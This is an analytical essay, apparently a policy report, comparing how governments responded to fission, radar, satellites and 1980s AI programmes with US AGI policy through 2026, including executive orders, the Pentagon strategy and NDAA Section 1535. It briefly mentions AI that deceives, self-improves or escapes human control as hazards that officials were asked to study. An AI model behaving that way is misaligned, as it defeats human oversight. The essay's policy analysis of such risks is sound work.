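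Polls that ask only about AI don't show how it ranks against other issues. In a May poll by Fox News (2026), 77% of voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. In September, 71% of voters favoured candidates who back stricter guardrails on AI. A voter can sincerely hold both views and still choose a candidate based on the cost of housing. Officials who look only at the 71% will therefore overestimate the political reward for acting. Few voters would object if they did act, though, which officials may miss if they look only at AI's last place among 13 issues.

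Priorities can also change quickly. In Blue Rose's ranking, AI was low but had risen more over the past year than any other issue. Jain compares it to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but how badly it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. Baumgartner and Jones describe this sort of jump, in which a widely held opinion has little political effect for years and then suddenly has a large one. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that the trigger for AI will be a crisis.

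November's congressional elections were an early test, and AI Safety Newsletter (2026) summarized them as "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation". This is weak evidence that AI decided many votes, though, since candidates can win for many reasons, and Bores lost after making AI safety his cause.

### The officials who decide

Public support matters most for the strongest commitments on the scale. A law that lets officials halt a company's training run has to pass Congress, and legislators are more likely to vote for it if their constituents care. Weaker commitments need much less public support. An intelligence chief can assign eight analysts to AGI without consulting anyone outside the service, much as the asteroid survey went ahead without a popular movement.

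Most of a country's decisions about AGI probably depend on between 100 and 1,000 people. They include the head of government and close advisers, the heads of defence and intelligence agencies, a few committee chairs, and the staff who decide what these people read. National polls don't measure this group's beliefs, because a random sample of 2,000 adults would probably include none of them.

By mid-2026, about 40 of the 535 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or the loss of control over AI, up from a handful in early 2023. If the handful was five, the number has doubled roughly once a year. That is fast for a legislature, but 40 members is still only 7% of Congress, and in polls at the time, a quarter or more of voters expected AI to cause human extinction. Legislators seem to have lagged behind the public on this subject, and there is little sign that voters were holding them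 back.

Extreme risks from AI also got little attention in international diplomacy. Among 1,534 written submissions to the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI governance, about 7% raised something like loss of control, and fewer than 1% discussed extinction or humanity's permanent loss of power. The submissions came from organisations already interested in AI governance. Some of these organisations take the extreme risks seriously in private but leave them out of official documents for fear of losing influence, so the percentages understate what people believe, though they may be a fair measure of what officials hear.

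Counts of speeches and submissions can also overstate how seriously officials take AGI, because they record only the lowest level of commitment. They can understate it too, because intelligence officers seldom reveal what they expect from a new technology, and a service that had been tracking AGI closely for years would have good reasons to keep quiet. Reliable evidence of what such people believed, and when, usually comes decades later from declassified files.

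## How early security services recognised earlier technologies

Files on the atomic bomb, open for decades, show how several governments responded to the same discovery. In December 1938, the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium atoms split into lighter ones when hit by neutrons, which physicists soon named fission. Hahn published almost at once, so scientists in every major power had the same facts within weeks. All five main powers in the Second World War looked into building a bomb. The philosopher Ord (2022) calls this "something of a natural experiment" in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

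Each atom that splits releases energy and a few neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. By the end of April 1939, a French team had published measurements suggesting that enough neutrons came out to keep a reaction going, and the New York Times had printed an article about the possible explosions. But nobody knew whether a bomb would be small enough to carry or whether making one would take years or decades.

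### One discovery, four governments

In the table below, "first attention" is the date when officials took up the subject. "Full commitment" is a decision to produce bombs, rather than to study whether anyone could.

| Country | Discovery to first attention | Attention to full commitment | Commitment to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10 months (October 1939) | 38 months (December 1942) | 31 months to a bomb (July 1945) |
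| Britain | 4 months (April 1939) | 28 months (August 1941) | 24 months to a merger with the American project (August 1943) |
| Germany | 4 months (April 1939) | Never; the army decided against it after about 34 months (early 1942) | No bomb |
| Soviet Union | 19 months (July 1940) | 61 months (August 1945) | 48 months to a bomb (August 1949) |

Some of these dates are debatable. Roosevelt approved research and development in October 1941, and if that counts as full commitment, the second American interval becomes 14 months shorter and the third 14 months longer. Ord dates the official Soviet programme to 1939, while the table uses the month when the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium commission. Britain's 1941 decision did not come with money for full-sized factories.

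All four governments noticed fission at least five years before the first bomb test, which supports the optimists on attention. But the two that noticed first, Britain and Germany, did not build a bomb during the war. The countries differed much more in whether and how quickly they moved from attention to commitment than in when they noticed.

### A calculation in Birmingham

British officials began looking into atomic bombs because physicists feared Germany would get the uranium ore in the Belgian Congo. In April 1939 the warning reached Hastings Ismay, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, who asked the government's scientific adviser Henry Tizard for an opinion. Tizard put the odds against anyone making a bomb at 100,000 to 1. The government asked for experiments anyway, but by February 1940 the physicist in charge of one team had failed to get a chain reaction and thought the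 work wasn't worth continuing.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, greatly reduced the estimate of how much uranium a bomb would need. Security rules kept them off the secret work on radar because they were enemy aliens. A French estimate of 1939 had put the smallest explosive mass of uranium at 44 tons, or 13 tons inside a casing that reflected neutrons back. Over 99% of natural uranium is uranium-238, which tends to stop a chain reaction, and 0.7% is the lighter uranium-235. Frisch and Peierls estimated that a pound or two of pure uranium-235 would be enough, if it could be separated out.

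They set this out in a memorandum in March 1940, and a committee of scientists, later code-named MAUD, met on 10 April to examine it. But the universities paid for the research until September, when the Ministry of Aircraft Production signed contracts with four of them worth £7,500 in total.

The MAUD Committee (1941) reported in July that its members had begun with "more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb could be built. It estimated that about 25 pounds of uranium-235 would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. A factory able to supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. At the end of August, Winston Churchill told the military chiefs that he was "quite content with the existing explosives" but felt that Britain shouldn't stand in the way of improvement. The chiefs agreed, and Britain started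 a bomb programme under the name Tube Alloys.

Ord calculates that the American factories for uranium-235 cost more than 40 times what the committee had estimated, and that each bomb cost about 70 times as much to produce as estimated. Britain, under bombardment and short of skilled workers, could not have paid this much during the war, and in August 1943 it merged its project with the American one.

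### Three slow years in Washington

The American government heard about fission from another refugee, Leo Szilard, who had thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933. In August 1939 he helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, warning that very powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany might be working on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, delivered the letter on 11 October. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) recounts that Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about the money, but changed his mind over breakfast the next day.

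Roosevelt set up a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. On 1 November, it recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide for experiments. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* records that the first payment was $6,000 from the Army and Navy, which Briggs reported to the White House on 20 February 1940. Private foundations paid for most of the research in those two years. The United States reached assessment on the five-level scale within a year of the discovery and then stayed at that level.

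Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, had much better access to the president than the refugees did. In June 1940, as France was falling, he got Roosevelt to approve a National Defense Research Committee in less than ten minutes, and the committee took over the uranium work. But Bush wanted evidence that a bomb would matter in the coming war. In May 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences told him that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and in July a second panel could not promise any immediate use.

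A draft of the MAUD report reached Bush a few days later. The British thought a bomb was about two years away, and had a specific plan for making one. They had also realised, as the Americans had not, that it would need fast neutrons, because slow ones would let the uranium blow itself apart before much of it had split. The American panel's forecast of the timing turned out to be right, since the first test did not take place until July 1945, but officials acted on the British forecast because it gave them a reason to start.

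Gosling credits the British draft with turning the American effort around. Ord gives more weight to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist at Birmingham who flew to the United States that August to find out why nobody had responded. He learned that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant went to Ernest Lawrence, the leading experimental physicist at Berkeley, and Lawrence pressed the case in Washington. Both accounts may be true, since Bush needed both the calculation and American scientists he trusted to vouch for it.

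On 9 October 1941, Vannevar Bush briefed Roosevelt, who told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but not to begin production. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, another panel confirmed a month later that a bomb would work and estimated that separating the uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million. Roosevelt returned the panel's report on 19 January 1942, six weeks after Pearl Harbor, with a handwritten "OK" and advice to keep it in a safe.

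The Army appointed Leslie Groves to run the atomic bomb project in September 1942. On 28 December, Roosevelt approved a plan for full-scale factories that Gosling prices at $500 million, about 83,000 times the first payment, made less than three years earlier. By Ord's count, the government spent about $15 million on the bomb in the three years before Groves took over and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Baumgartner and Jones's model of policy change would predict this pattern, in which budgets barely move for years and then jump.

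Historians disagree about whether the US government was bound to approve a full-scale atomic bomb project. Gosling thinks the approval of December 1942 followed naturally from the tentative steps of 1939, through a series of small decisions that each committed the government a little further. Wellerstein, in *The Manhattan Project*, considers the outcome unexpected and improbable. Bush was initially sceptical, and the British happened to intervene. Almost everything the president knew came through Bush, so hardly anyone was in a position to object. Wellerstein thinks the government might well have delayed the project or never begun it if more officials had been involved. Germany made a similar start but reached a different decision, which supports his view.

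### Germany's decision not to build

German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April 1939, and the army began a research project straight afterwards. In early 1942, its ordnance office reviewed the work and asked whether a major effort would help win the war. According to Wellerstein, the reviewers judged a bomb technically feasible but too expensive, risky and slow, especially as they expected the war to end soon in Germany's favour. Germany kept a small programme to build a nuclear reactor. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later recalled being so surprised by how little money the physicists wanted that he offered them more.

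The physicists had made mistakes, including a faulty measurement that led them to reject graphite, which the Americans used in their reactors. But Wellerstein argues that the decision was based more on a judgment about resources and risk than on ignorance. The reviewers were also right about timing. The United States was richer and nobody was bombing its factories, yet it did not test a bomb until ten weeks after Germany surrendered.

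So a government can assess a technology competently and still decline to build it. Whether officials have studied AGI, and what they concluded, is therefore better evidence of how seriously a government takes it than whether there is a crash programme, which is what people often look for. That test would overlook the German army of 1942, which knew about fission but had no crash programme.

### Moscow's spies and the missing papers

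Soviet intelligence had some of the best information of any service, but for a while it made little difference. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a Soviet spy who was private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report. Ord points out that the Soviets had it at about the same time as American scientists, or slightly earlier. But Germany had invaded that June, most Soviet physicists had moved to more urgent war work, and Lavrenty Beria, the head of the security service, suspected that the reports were disinformation.

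Georgy Flyorov, a 29-year-old physicist serving in the air force, reached the same conclusion without secret intelligence. He looked through foreign journals for reactions to his own work on fission, found none, and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing. He concluded that they must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet programme. It is unclear whether Stalin read the letter. In September Stalin ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium, but in 1943 the project still had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff.

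Stalin fully committed to building a bomb only on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, when he put Beria in charge of an all-out programme. Ord explains the delay by comparing a bomb project to an auction in which every bidder pays, including the losers. A government that spends too little, or attempts something impossible, loses the money and gets no weapon. The most valuable secret was therefore that a bomb could be made, and the Americans revealed it by using one. Ord reports estimates that espionage saved the Soviets one or two years, but spies could not prove feasibility as convincingly as the explosion did.

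Waiting for someone else to succeed worked for Stalin because the United States did not use its four-year nuclear monopoly to stop him. A government that waited for proof of AGI would be relying on similar restraint from whoever built it first, and might have much less than four years to catch up.

### What moved officials

In Britain and the United States, the turning point was Frisch and Peierls's calculation suggesting that an atomic bomb was within reach. It was persuasive even though, as Wellerstein notes, the Germans estimated the amount of uranium more accurately. In Germany, a more realistic picture of the difficulties made officials less willing to pay for the work. Similarly, an honest AGI forecast of "perhaps ten years, at enormous cost" could lead to less action than an overconfident "two years".

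Fear of a rival also mattered in both countries, though it was mostly mistaken. The German army had turned down a large programme about ten months before Roosevelt approved the factories. Ord finds it surprising that the Allies did so little to spy on German nuclear research, since they were willing to send saboteurs against the heavy-water plant that supplied it. They made no serious effort to find out how far the Germans had got until after the invasion of France in 1944. A suspected AGI project in another country could start a race just as easily, even if the project did not exist.

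How quickly governments acted depended heavily on who brought them the warning. Szilard understood the danger before almost anyone, but he needed Einstein's name and Sachs's friendship with the president to get the government's attention. Briggs held up the British findings by filing them. Each government relied on so few people that one well-connected enthusiast or one unhelpful official could change the schedule by months. Persuading a few people can be enough when an executive can spend secretly in wartime, but it is less likely to be enough for AGI measures that have to pass a legislature.

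The Second World War sped up the atomic bomb only in the United States, which was rich and safe enough to take the risk. After Pearl Harbor, the American programme got money easily, and its total cost equalled only about nine days of the country's war spending. Elsewhere, the war took Soviet physicists away from uranium, left Britain unable to afford the factories, and gave the Germans a reason to prefer weapons they could use sooner.

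### Radar and the value of a cheap test

The MAUD Committee considered it an outstanding difficulty that nobody could test the main principle of its plan on a small scale, whereas British radar could be tested that way. In the early 1930s the Air Ministry had no good way to stop bombers, and had offered £1,000 to anyone who could build a "death ray" that would kill a sheep at a hundred yards. In January 1935 an official asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a government radio laboratory, whether such a ray was possible. His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that it was not feasible, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect.

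Hugh Dowding, the air marshal in charge of research, wanted to see radar work before he paid for it. On 26 February, Watson-Watt and Wilkins parked a van in a field near the BBC's transmitter at Daventry while a bomber flew back and forth. Their receiver picked up radio waves reflected off the bomber at up to eight miles. The ministry found roughly £10,000 for development within weeks, and in December the Treasury agreed to pay for the first five stations. The Royal Air Force began using the first station in 1937, and a chain of them guarded the coast when war came in 1939.

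The British government went from a radar demonstration to a funded defence system in ten months, while the United States took more than three years to get from Einstein's letter to bomb factories. The radar test was cheap and took one morning, the Air Ministry already wanted a way to stop bombers, and no industry opposed it. AGI is harder to demonstrate in advance than radar was, but easier than the bomb. Nobody can demonstrate AGI before it exists, but officials can watch an AI break into a computer network or run an experiment, and such demonstrations could persuade them as the Daventry test persuaded Dowding.

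How quickly governments recognised radar depends on the starting date. They took 31 years if one counts from 1904, when the German inventor Christian Hülsmeyer detected ships with radio waves but failed to interest the German navy. In 1922, two researchers at a US Navy laboratory noticed that a passing ship disturbed a radio signal and proposed using the effect, but their superiors did not take up the proposal.

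### Satellites before and after Sputnik

The US government had an excellent forecast about satellites and did little with it for years. In May 1946 Project RAND, then part of the Douglas Aircraft Company, gave the Army Air Forces a design for a "world-circling spaceship". Its engineers thought the country could launch a 500-pound satellite within about five years for $150 million, and predicted that the launch would have an effect on the world comparable to that of the atomic bomb.

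The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, more than eleven years later. Americans reacted much as the engineers had expected, although the satellite was Soviet. Within a year, President Eisenhower created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA) and NASA, whose annual budget passed $5 billion in the mid-1960s. Sputnik fits Kingdon's theory well because it opened a policy window for space enthusiasts who already had written plans. It also came from a rival, which made inaction look dangerous.

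The US government had taken some interest in satellites before Sputnik. In 1954 RAND recommended building one that could photograph the Soviet Union, and in 1956 the Air Force hired Lockheed to develop it on a small budget. Eisenhower also announced plans for a scientific satellite in 1955. His advisers wanted to establish that satellites could legally pass over other countries, and after Sputnik one of them told him that the Russians had unintentionally done the United States a good turn by setting that precedent. People outside government saw only complacency and then panic.

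Whether secretly recognising a technology's importance is enough depends on how much work remains. The Air Force project gave the government a head start on spy satellites, and in August 1960 a capsule returned from orbit with more pictures of Soviet territory than all earlier spy plane flights had taken. But even with plans and plenty of money, the government did not get those pictures until almost three years after Sputnik.

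### The machine intelligence that did not arrive

In 1983, DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative to build military computers that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA requested about $600 million for the first five years. It planned a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force fighter pilots, and a system to help Navy commanders manage a battle.

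In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer designed for logical reasoning instead of arithmetic. The next year the American computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in a popular book that Japan might come to dominate computing. Britain responded with a £350 million research programme of its own. Within about two years, several governments had become convinced that thinking machines were a strategic asset.

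The promised machines did not arrive. DARPA's experimental vehicle drove slowly along a test road near Denver, and its cameras worked poorly in shadows and changing light. Much of the rest of the initiative depended on expert systems, programs that follow rules written by human specialists, which failed in situations the specialists hadn't foreseen. By the late 1980s DARPA had cut back its AI research and was putting more of the money into faster computers. The initiative ended in 1993 after spending about $1 billion. The Japanese had spent around $400 million on machines that few people wanted, partly because ordinary computers had become much faster.

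DARPA had many of the things that led to the atomic bomb, including a rival, respected scientists and money, but it had nothing like Frisch and Peierls's calculation. Nobody could say how much computing power or how many rules a thinking machine would need, so the programme relied on the hope that separate advances in chips, software and vision would combine. Mitre and Predd's complaint that AI has no fission moment would have been fair in 1983. It is less fair now because researchers can measure how AI models' abilities increase as companies add computing power, although these measurements don't show how far away AGI is.

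DARPA's false alarm about thinking machines in 1983 cost a billion dollars over ten years. That was a small part of the American defence budget, and the money supported research on chips, parallel computing and robot vision that later proved useful. Less visibly, the false alarm may have damaged the credibility of later predictions. An official who had watched DARPA promise thinking machines had good reason to discount the next person who promised them, and some officials who dismissed AGI in the 2010s had probably learned that lesson.

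### The cases nobody remembers

People who argue about AGI tend to choose examples from a short list of famous technologies, which distorts the evidence. Suppose officials hear fifty warnings about revolutionary technologies, of which five are right. If they can't tell the warnings apart and act on half of them, they will back two or three of the five real technologies. A historian who studies only the successful technologies will conclude that the government recognised about half of them in time, and will miss the more than twenty failures on which it wasted money.

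Among the documented failures, the United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 on a nuclear-powered bomber that never flew under nuclear power, and American intelligence agencies paid for research on psychic spying until 1995. Both cases show that security services sometimes take improbable technologies very seriously. They also make government interest weaker evidence that a technology is important, because a state can fund a programme for fifteen years without it ever working.

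Missed opportunities leave few traces, because a rejected proposal usually stays in somebody's files. The British Air Ministry turned down Frank Whittle's jet engine in 1930, and the War Office saw no need in 1935 to keep Szilard's patent on the chain reaction secret. Historians know about the first decision only because the engine later worked, and about the second because Szilard became famous. An inventor who had a sound idea but gave up would not appear in any book on the subject.

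Secrecy also hides successes. Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, several years before academics published the methods that now protect internet payments. Until GCHQ disclosed this in 1997, anyone judging the agency by public evidence would have thought it had missed one of the most important ideas in its field. But GCHQ had not fully seen the value of the discovery and had made little use of it.

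The fission comparison suffers less from these problems because it includes nearly every government that faced the choice in a given period, not just the one that succeeded. It leaves out Japan, which had a programme with about 100 researchers. But four cases are few, and they aren't independent, because British scientists persuaded the Americans and Soviet spies copied both. If Frisch and Peierls had not done their calculation in Birmingham, three of the four timelines might have been different.

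### Who does the building

The biggest difference between fission and AGI is who pays for the work. At its peak in 1944, the Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of American economic output and employed roughly 125,000 people. No company would have risked that much on an unproven weapon with one possible customer, so nobody could build a bomb until a government had taken the idea seriously. Early recognition of the bomb is therefore little evidence that governments will recognise AGI in time, because private companies are trying to build AGI with their own money and could finish before any government has taken it seriously.

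While the US government hesitated between 1939 and 1942, the American atomic bomb hardly advanced, so the government lost time only relative to Germany. If officials hesitate for three years over AGI, companies will keep developing it. Intervals as long as those in the table would therefore matter more today.

Ord also notes that the world is not on the brink of total war and that AI, unlike the bomb, is not primarily a weapon, so governments may feel less pressure to race. He treats the history of the bomb as a source of useful warnings rather than a guide to how AI will unfold.

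AI companies work largely in public, which makes their progress easier for governments to follow. Flyorov had to infer an American programme from a gap in the journals, but an official today can read the companies' plans and try their products. That advantage could shrink if companies publish less as they get close to AGI, as nuclear physicists did from 1940. Officials who rely on public releases would then think progress was slowing when it was speeding up, unless somebody in government was watching for a drop in publication.

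Secrets would probably leak. Ord estimates from the Soviet record that even a group with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas to rivals between two months and two years after each breakthrough. Most of the thieves would work for governments, so a foreign intelligence service might learn that an American company was close to AGI before the US government did. Similarly, Moscow had the MAUD summary while Briggs kept the full report in his files.

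## What the United States did before April 2026

On 30 October 2023, eleven months after the release of ChatGPT, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*, the US government's first measure aimed at AI more powerful than any that then existed. It required companies to tell the Commerce Department if they planned to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any known model had used. They had to report on the training, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. The order didn't mention AGI, but its list of dangers included models that could escape human control through deception.

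Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets a president demand information from industry for national defence. The Commerce Department used it to question leading developers in early 2024, and in September it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports. The order only just reached the authority level of the five-level scale. Companies had to answer the government's questions, but no official could stop a training run based on the answers.

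This authority lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. The Commerce Department never finished its reporting rule. In another order three days later, the White House (2025) told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to write a new action plan. Trump could remove Biden's requirements without Congress because it hadn't put any of them into law.

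### The 2024 memorandum and what its authors believed

Biden's order also called for a more detailed document on national security, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Biden issued that document, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 24 October 2024. It runs to nearly 40 pages and gives many agencies specific tasks.

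The AI Safety Institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, was to test at least two frontier models before their release, if the companies agreed. It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether it could automate the development of other dangerous models. The NSA and the Energy Department would run classified tests in their own fields, and intelligence agencies would help protect AI developers from foreign spies.

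The memorandum covered "frontier" AI rather than AGI, and treated it as both an asset and a hazard. But it called for testing whether AI can build AI, and most of the shortest AGI forecasts depend on that happening. The memorandum therefore reached the assessment level and, by giving named agencies lasting duties, part of the organisation level. It couldn't provide money, and the Commerce Department needed the companies' consent to run its tests.

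At least one senior official expected AGI soon. Ben Buchanan, Biden's former special adviser on AI, said in a March 2025 episode of The Ezra Klein Show, "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming", that he disliked the term AGI but thought systems that fit it would probably arrive within a few years, quite likely during Trump's presidency.

Buchanan had already left office when he made his statement, so it did not commit the government to anything. But it shows that official documents can understate what officials believe. It also counts against the idea that governments will act strongly once the right people are convinced. Buchanan was the White House's adviser on AI and expected AGI within one presidential term, yet the administration only required AI companies to answer questions and left testing voluntary.

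### The call for an AGI Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission went much further in November 2024. Its first recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to and acquire AGI, and it asked for two measures.

One was authority for the government to sign broad, multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the money to pay for them. Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, so it is risky for a company to build a huge data centre based on a government order. A multi-year contract would reduce that risk.

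The other was a "DX" rating, the higher of the Pentagon's two priority ratings for industrial orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, and the Pentagon reserves the rating for a few programmes, such as its new nuclear missile submarines. If AI had the rating, a company making chips or electrical transformers would have to fill the AGI project's orders before those of its other customers.

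The commission proposed both resources and authority, but the authority was over suppliers. Neither measure would have let an official halt a dangerous project, because the commission saw AGI purely as an asset to win. Critics also pointed out that the commission hadn't shown that China was running a similar programme.

The commission can only advise, and Congress adopted neither measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) summarises the AI sections of the following year's defence act, which include no AGI programme, contracting power of this kind or DX rating. The recommendation only drew attention, though some of its ideas reappeared in weaker forms.

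### The AI Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

Trump's advisers published the AI Action Plan in July 2025. It recommends more than 90 actions to win a race for AI, many of which aim to build data centres faster, export American AI and get agencies to use it. It doesn't mention AGI. Under one of its milder proposals, which resembles the DX rating, the Pentagon would arrange priority access to cloud computing during a national emergency.

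The plan pays some attention to AI's dangers. It asks the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Trump administration's new name for the AI Safety Institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. It also recommends research on understanding and controlling AI systems. So after the repeal of Biden's order, the government could still assess AI to some extent, but it could no longer demand companies' test results.

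The plan came with no budget or new legal powers, so its effects depended on what agencies did with it. For example, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress in May 2026 that his office had cut the time needed to award some contracts from years to as little as 45 days since the plan came out (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). This substantially improves the Pentagon's ability to buy AI, but it has little to do with preparing for AGI.

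In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The mission is meant to speed up science by combining the Energy Department's supercomputers and research data into one platform, where AI models can propose hypotheses and help run experiments. Trump's order doesn't mention AGI, so the comparison is misleading if it suggests a project to build it.

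The order relied on existing budgets for funding, and in December the department announced investments of more than $320 million. This spending reaches the resources level, but it is for AI as a scientific tool. It is also less than a thousandth of the $400 billion that private companies invested in AI infrastructure in 2025, by Stanley's figures. Unlike the original Manhattan Project, the Genesis Mission is a small addition to work that companies were already doing.

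### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, made a much larger commitment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued three memoranda on 9 January 2026 and gave a speech about them three days later (Holland & Knight, *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, 2026). In one memorandum, an AI strategy, Hegseth calls military AI adoption a race and orders the armed forces to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026).

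The strategy does mention the hazard, but states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Kraus 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what people intend. Hegseth had evidently heard of the risk and accepted it, so more information about alignment might not have changed his mind.

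Hegseth also gave a team the power to waive internal Pentagon requirements that slow AI projects down, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. These include some rules on testing and data sharing, but the team cannot waive requirements imposed by law. In February, the demand for fewer restrictions led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over contract terms.

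The Pentagon's spending and staffing show the same priorities, as it evidently found money for AI much more easily than people to check how the military used it. Its budget plan for fiscal 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, of which $9.4 billion was for aerial drones (Axios, 2026). By February 2026, the office responsible since 2022 for overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

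Under this strategy, according to Stanley's statement, more than 1.2 million people had used the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI models by May, and the platform had deployed over 60,000 AI agents. Stanley also said that Maven, another system, had helped American forces strike about 13,000 targets in the campaign against Iran. He argued that the Pentagon should exploit the private sector's enormous investments in AI rather than try to outspend it.

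Stanley also described a plan for national computing centres of at least 100 megawatts, able to train very large models on classified data. Such centres could one day help a government build its own frontier models, but Stanley gave no budget for them, and the statement never mentions AGI. The statement is one of the clearest examples of a government prizing AI without planning for AGI, as some people expect governments to do.

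### How an AGI committee became an AI Futures committee

Congress, however, had just ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI. The order began with *S. 2604*, a bill that Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on 31 July 2025. The bill would have created an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" of senior defence officials.

In August, Representative John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with China, proposed a more ambitious Pentagon initiative in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025). Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill offered by LaHood, Moolenaar seeks to secure, protect American AI* reports that he had already called AI "a strategic asset" when backing a bill to protect it from theft. But his amendment also required the Pentagon to study AI that deceives people, improves itself or acts against its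 developers' intentions.

Congress settled on Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual law that sets defence policy. The section drew on a Senate provision and a House provision, according to *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that says it helped shape both.

| | Rounds's bill | Moolenaar's amendment | Section 1535 as enacted |
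|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Initiative run by one Pentagon office | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Meaning of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | Undefined, but included in "advanced artificial intelligence" | Undefined |
| Hazards from America's own AI | Ethical and policy guardrails | Study of misaligned AI, war games and crisis plans | Guardrails against misuse, and human power to override AI |
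| Money | Consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Recommend resources | Estimate broad resource needs |
| Reports to Congress | One, by 31 January 2027 | First within 90 days, then every 180 days | One, by 31 January 2027 |
| Expiry | 31 December 2027 | After ten years | 31 December 2027 |

The House passed the act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). These majorities are almost no evidence of support for AGI planning, because the act has 1,259 pages and Congress passes a version of it every year. But the committee shows that a few interested legislators can get a provision on AGI into law without making it a popular cause.

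AGI disappeared from the committee's name but not from its work. The full text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), names AGI in four of the committee's six duties, which are to:

1. write a policy, in advance, for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI;
2. analyse the technologies that could lead to AGI, such as frontier models, AI agents and chips modelled on the brain;
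3. assess how America's adversaries may use AI, including any attempt to build AGI;
4. study how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders;
5. develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with guardrails, measurable goals and estimates of the money and people required;
6. analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, including AGI, and develop defences.

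Dropping the definition may matter more than changing the name. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to borrow a definition from IBM, under which AGI can match people at any task. Rounds's version required only the potential to match them at most cognitive tasks. A committee could fulfil the law using either definition, but it could conclude that AGI is remote under IBM's and might decide that it is already close under Rounds's.

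Congress also left the ideas closest to a Manhattan Project out of Section 1535. Rounds had proposed loans and purchase commitments, a small step towards the financing that the US-China commission wanted, and Moolenaar had proposed that the Pentagon assess a "hypothetical centralized, highly secure" project to develop advanced AI. The section goes further than Rounds's bill on one hazard by requiring the committee to consider whether commanders could override an AI. But nearly all the committee's duties concern the Pentagon's own AI or an adversary's, so they mostly wouldn't cover an American company that lost control of a model.

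### A powerful committee with no staff of its own

The Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly lead the committee. Its other members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard; four under secretaries responsible for purchasing, research, intelligence and the budget; and the chief digital and AI officer. The defence secretary can add representatives from elsewhere in the department.

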